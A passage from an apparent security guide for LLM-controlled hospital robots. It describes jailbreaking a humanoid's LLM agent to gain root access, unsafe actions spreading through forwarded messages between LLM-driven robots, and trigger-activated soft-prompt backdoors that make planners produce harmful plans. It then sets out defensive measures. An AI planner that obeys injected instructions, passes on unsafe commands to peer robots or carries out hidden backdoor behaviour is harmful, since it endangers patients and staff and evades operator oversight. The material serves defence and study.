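ROS 2 has security features, but the builder has to turn them on. Until then, programs don't have to prove their identity, and any program that can reach the robot's ROS 2 network can usually read its topics and publish to them. This is convenient in a laboratory, where engineers often connect new programs, but risky in a hospital.

ROS 2 usually sends its messages through DDS, an industrial messaging standard with its own security functions. SROS2 is a set of tools for setting up these functions. The builder creates a certificate authority, which certifies the identity of each program. Every program, or group of programs, gets a secret key, a certificate and a signed file of permissions. Programs verify each other's certificates and permissions before they exchange messages, and can encrypt those messages.

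For the delivery robot, the permissions might look like this:

| Program | May publish | May read |
|---|---|---|
| LLM planner | Proposed commands | Scene descriptions, refusals |
| Navigation software | Proposed velocities | Accepted destinations, laser readings, position |
| Command gate | `/cmd_vel`, accepted destinations, refusals | Proposed commands and velocities, laser readings, position |
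| Laser driver | Laser readings | Nothing |
| Controller | Position | `/cmd_vel` |

The table includes the navigation software because it also produces velocities. ROSClaw's policy would let the software drive the robot within its own limits, but here its velocities have to pass the gate like any others.

A visitor's laptop has no certificate, so the robot's programs ignore its messages, and the laptop can't read the encrypted camera images. A planner controlled by an attacker can't publish to `/cmd_vel`. The programs would also ignore the false laser readings from the simulated test described earlier, unless the attacker had the laser driver's key.

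SROS2 permissions apply to whole topics. They can allow the gate to publish velocities but can't limit those velocities to 1.0 metre per second, so the robot still needs the gate's range test. The builder also has to choose the strict setting, called enforce. In permissive mode, a program with no key still starts, without protection, and an engineer who switches to that mode to fix a fault may forget to switch back.

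A valid certificate identifies the program that sent a message but doesn't make the message correct. If a printed notice has misled the planner, its call to go to Station 103 still comes from the right program, with the right key and permission to send it. Feng and colleagues also mention attacks that deceive the laser scanner itself, so that the genuine driver publishes a false reading under its own certificate. And somebody with administrator rights on the robot's computer can probably copy the gate's key and publish velocities in its name.

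### Ways in that ROS 2 doesn't cover

A commercial robot usually has connections outside ROS 2. CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots* notes that humanoids now send data to the cloud and receive updates over the network as standard. Many robots also use Bluetooth for first set-up.

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw that security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered. Unitree's robots used Bluetooth to help owners connect them to Wi-Fi, and the flaw gave an attacker within range complete control. It was still present in the firmware on 20 September 2025 and affected the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The attack needs no language model, and ROSClaw's gate, which worked on both the Go2 and the G1, would not stop an attacker who came in over Bluetooth.

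Qu's *Skynet Starter Kit* describes how DARKNAVY, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, gained administrator control of a Unitree humanoid's computer by speaking or typing one sentence to the robot's LLM agent. By also exploiting a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, the team could take over any Unitree robot connected to the internet, including its camera and speaker.

A working gate limits even a jailbroken planner to permitted commands. Here, though, the attackers got from the agent to the computer it runs on, where the limits are stored. Qu's team also unlocked advanced movements that Unitree had disabled on consumer models. A permitted-command list stored on the same computer would be just as exposed.

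Qu repeated a takeover for a journalist. After about a minute, the humanoid stopped responding to its handheld controller and rushed at the journalist, swinging its fist (Qiao, 2025, *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*). Qu's colleague Xuangan Xiao explained that the attacker first takes control remotely and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly.

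Part of the explanation is who buys these machines. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Qiao that about 80% of Unitree's quadrupeds in 2024 went to research, education and consumers. These robots often came with remote login and low-level motor control switched on because developers want both. A company that turns one into a hospital porter has to find and close these interfaces itself.

The DARKNAVY researchers also demonstrated an attack at GEEKCon, a security contest, in Shanghai in 2025. GEEKCON (2025) lists a special award to Qu and Zikai Xu for remotely hijacking robots through several previously unknown flaws. DARKNAVY founded the contest, so the award is not an independent assessment. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that the hijacked robot then used short-range radio to take over a second robot that wasn't connected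 to any network. Qu's account covers only the first takeover, so the evidence for the second is a press report. The second takeover is plausible, though, because Makris and Finisterre warned that the Bluetooth flaw they reported could spread from robot to robot in a similar way. Disconnecting a robot from Wi-Fi is therefore not enough to protect it if its other radios stay on.

### Robots that mislead each other

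Cooperating robots can also spread an attack through ordinary messages, without any flaw in their software. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested this in simulation in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (May 2026). Each robot had its own LLM, and the robots coordinated by sending each other sentences. The attacker could talk to only one of them. In the three scenarios, robots patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital with private areas, or escorted dangerous cargo.

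The tests produced 832 unsafe events, such as a robot leaving its zone or switching on its camera in a private area. The first robot directly triggered 320 of them (38.5%). The other 512 came from messages that robots had forwarded, and in 86 cases the influence had passed through at least five steps.

A model's resistance to direct attacks was a poor guide to how far an attack would spread. These are the results for the warehouse:

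| Model | Security score for one robot, out of 100 | Spread to other robots, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100.0 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3 | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100.0 | 0.62 |

The spread score gives more weight to violations that arrived through several robots, so 0.62 doesn't mean 62% of the robots misbehaved. Still, the attack spread even though GPT-5.1 had a perfect security score. A model may refuse a stranger's request and then accept a similar one from a teammate. All five models are now old, but the newest wasn't clearly better than the rest.

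The study also reports that the attacks were stealthy, which is harder to accept. It measures stealth as the share of all messages that came from other robots rather than the attacker. An outbreak with hundreds of strange messages between robots would therefore count as very stealthy. Nobody tested whether a person watching the robots would notice the attack.

The robots' limits were only in their prompts, and Huang and colleagues didn't test a separate gate. A gate on each robot should stop many of these events, because a rule against using the camera in a patient's room applies regardless of where the instruction came from. It would be less useful against a message that sent all 30 delivery robots to the same lift, since each trip might be permitted on its own. It wouldn't stop a robot-to-robot attack like the one at GEEKCon, where the attacker takes over the computer instead of influencing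 the planner.

### A planner trained by somebody else

An attacker may not need to break into anything if the robot's maker installs the altered model. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University built a backdoor for this situation in *MuTRAP* (2025).

They assumed an arrangement much like the hospital's. One general LLM runs on a central server, and each kind of robot has a small add-on that adapts the LLM to its work. The add-on is a soft prompt, a short series of trained numbers that the software combines with every order. If F is the central model, P the soft prompt and x the order, the plan is

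y = F(P, x)

The attack changes only P. Popular Science describes the backdoor as a bug in the planning model, but in the paper the central LLM is unaltered, so anyone inspecting its weights would find nothing wrong.

The attacker either supplies the training data for the soft prompt or does the training, and has no access to the central model or the robot's hardware. In Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, explains that this is realistic because many robotics companies don't train their own LLMs and may use a model from a third party that knows the field or has the computing power. The attacker must also get the trigger into an order later on. If the robot accepts speech from anyone nearby, the attacker could simply say the trigger while walking past.

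Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven open models, all small by current standards. When an order included a trigger, the plans contained between 97.3% and 100% of the intended harmful steps. Without a trigger, the plans contained none of those steps at least 99.4% of the time.

The altered planners also did their normal work as well as before. In a household simulator, all five planners tested completed slightly more tasks on average after the attack. Llama 2, for example, went from 68.8% to 70.7%. Results for individual tasks varied a lot in both directions, so the small average gains are probably due to chance. A company that tried the model on ordinary deliveries for a week before accepting it would have no reason to suspect tampering.

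The success rates are for written plans. The physical test used a UR5e robot arm on a Segway base, with a toy knife and a toy hand. The robot carried out a harmful plan and "cut" the toy hand, but this was a demonstration with no success rate. The Binghamton team didn't test proprietary models or tasks outside the home. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) also studies backdoors in robots that take commands through an LLM.

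Al Nahian and colleagues left defences for later work, but it is fairly easy to work out what a deterministic gate would do with a changed plan:

| Changed step | Does the gate stop it? |
|---|---|
| A command that isn't on the list | Yes |
| `cut(hand)`, where the list permits cutting only named foods | Yes |
| `move_arm(x, y, z)`, with the position of somebody's hand | Only if a separate sensor detects the hand |
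| A delivery to Station 103 instead of 101 | Not with a plain list, but yes with a signed mission |
| Permitted steps that do harm together | Only with a rule about the sequence |

Altaweel and colleagues built PROTEA, the step-by-step judge described earlier, for the case in the last row. A builder who uses such a judge should get it from a different supplier than the planner, since one dishonest supplier could tamper with both.

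In the paper, the attacker chooses harmful plans that the robot can carry out in its surroundings. An attacker who also had a copy of the permitted-command list could choose harmful plans that use only permitted commands. The gate reduces what a backdoor can do, but how much depends on how narrow the list is.

### Closing each route

To stop commands from bypassing the gate, the builder has to make it the only path to the motors. The most dependable way is to put the gate on a small separate computer wired between the robot's main computer and the motor controller. An attacker who takes over the main computer can then only propose commands. The small computer needs its own connection to a laser scanner or bumper, or the attacker can feed it false readings. The small computer adds cost, and it has to be simple enough that it rarely needs an update. If the robot has only one computer, SROS2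 permissions and closed developer interfaces are the next best option. In either case, the builder can test this by sending a slow velocity command from every program except the gate and checking that the wheels don't turn.

A second sensor helps protect against false readings. If the laser scanner reports an empty corridor while an ultrasonic sensor reports something 40 cm ahead, the gate should act on the nearer reading and stop the robot. This will sometimes cause a needless stop when one sensor is faulty.

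The main defence against a compromised service is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs. The speech service only needs to send transcripts and the planner only needs to send proposals, so neither is allowed to log in to the robot, install software, change settings or read the gate's key. An attacker who takes over the central server can then send bad proposals to 30 robots but can't rewrite their permitted-command lists. Least privilege doesn't protect privacy here, because the server receives the robots' camera images in normal operation and the attacker can keep them.

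The robot should install only updates signed by its maker. It should also refuse versions older than the one it has, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall a genuine old version with a known flaw. The maker's signature doesn't protect the robot if an attacker has stolen the maker's key or the maker has signed a bad update by mistake. The hospital could therefore require its own signature as well for any change to the gate or the list, while planner updates would need only the maker's. The second signature makes those changes slower, and somebody at the hospital has to understand what they are signing.

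Tampering is hardest to detect in the model. The builder can store a hash of the approved weights and check the weights against it each time the robot starts, which detects any later change. The hash has to cover soft prompts and other add-ons as well as the main model. But it can't detect a backdoor already in the file when the builder approved it. To guard against that, the builder needs to know who trained the add-on and on what data, or train it in-house.

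Testing may find some backdoors. In one of the Binghamton experiments, a small model had ten triggers, and unrelated words also set off the harmful plan up to 2.5% of the time. At that rate, adding random words to 100 ordinary orders would have about a 92% chance of revealing the backdoor (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰), if the trials were independent. With 20 triggers the rate was 1.6%, so the chance would be about 80%. An attacker who used fewer triggers, or chose them with this test in mind, might avoid detection, so finding no backdoor is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

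To keep an attack from spreading, each robot should have its own keys, so that a key copied from one can't be used to access the others. Staff should turn off Bluetooth after set-up if the robot doesn't need it. The robots can also exchange fixed messages such as LIFT_BUSY instead of sentences, and the gate can refuse to let another robot's message set a destination. This would make the robots worse at solving unexpected problems together, but delivery robots seldom need to do that.

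Logs can help show what happened after tampering, provided the planner can't alter them. The linked hashes described earlier would reveal edits to the gate's log if the latest hash is stored elsewhere. But that log covers only the commands the gate checked, so the motor controller should keep one too. Any movement in the motor log without a matching approval in the gate's log means that a command bypassed the gate. The robot's own safety stops and balance movements need labels so that they aren't mistaken for attacks.

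Recorded Future (2026), a security company, also advises operators to plan for taking a whole fleet offline. If a hospital learns that its 30 robots share a serious flaw, it may have to switch them all off until the maker fixes the flaw. The wards will still need medicine, so staff must be able to deliver it by hand.
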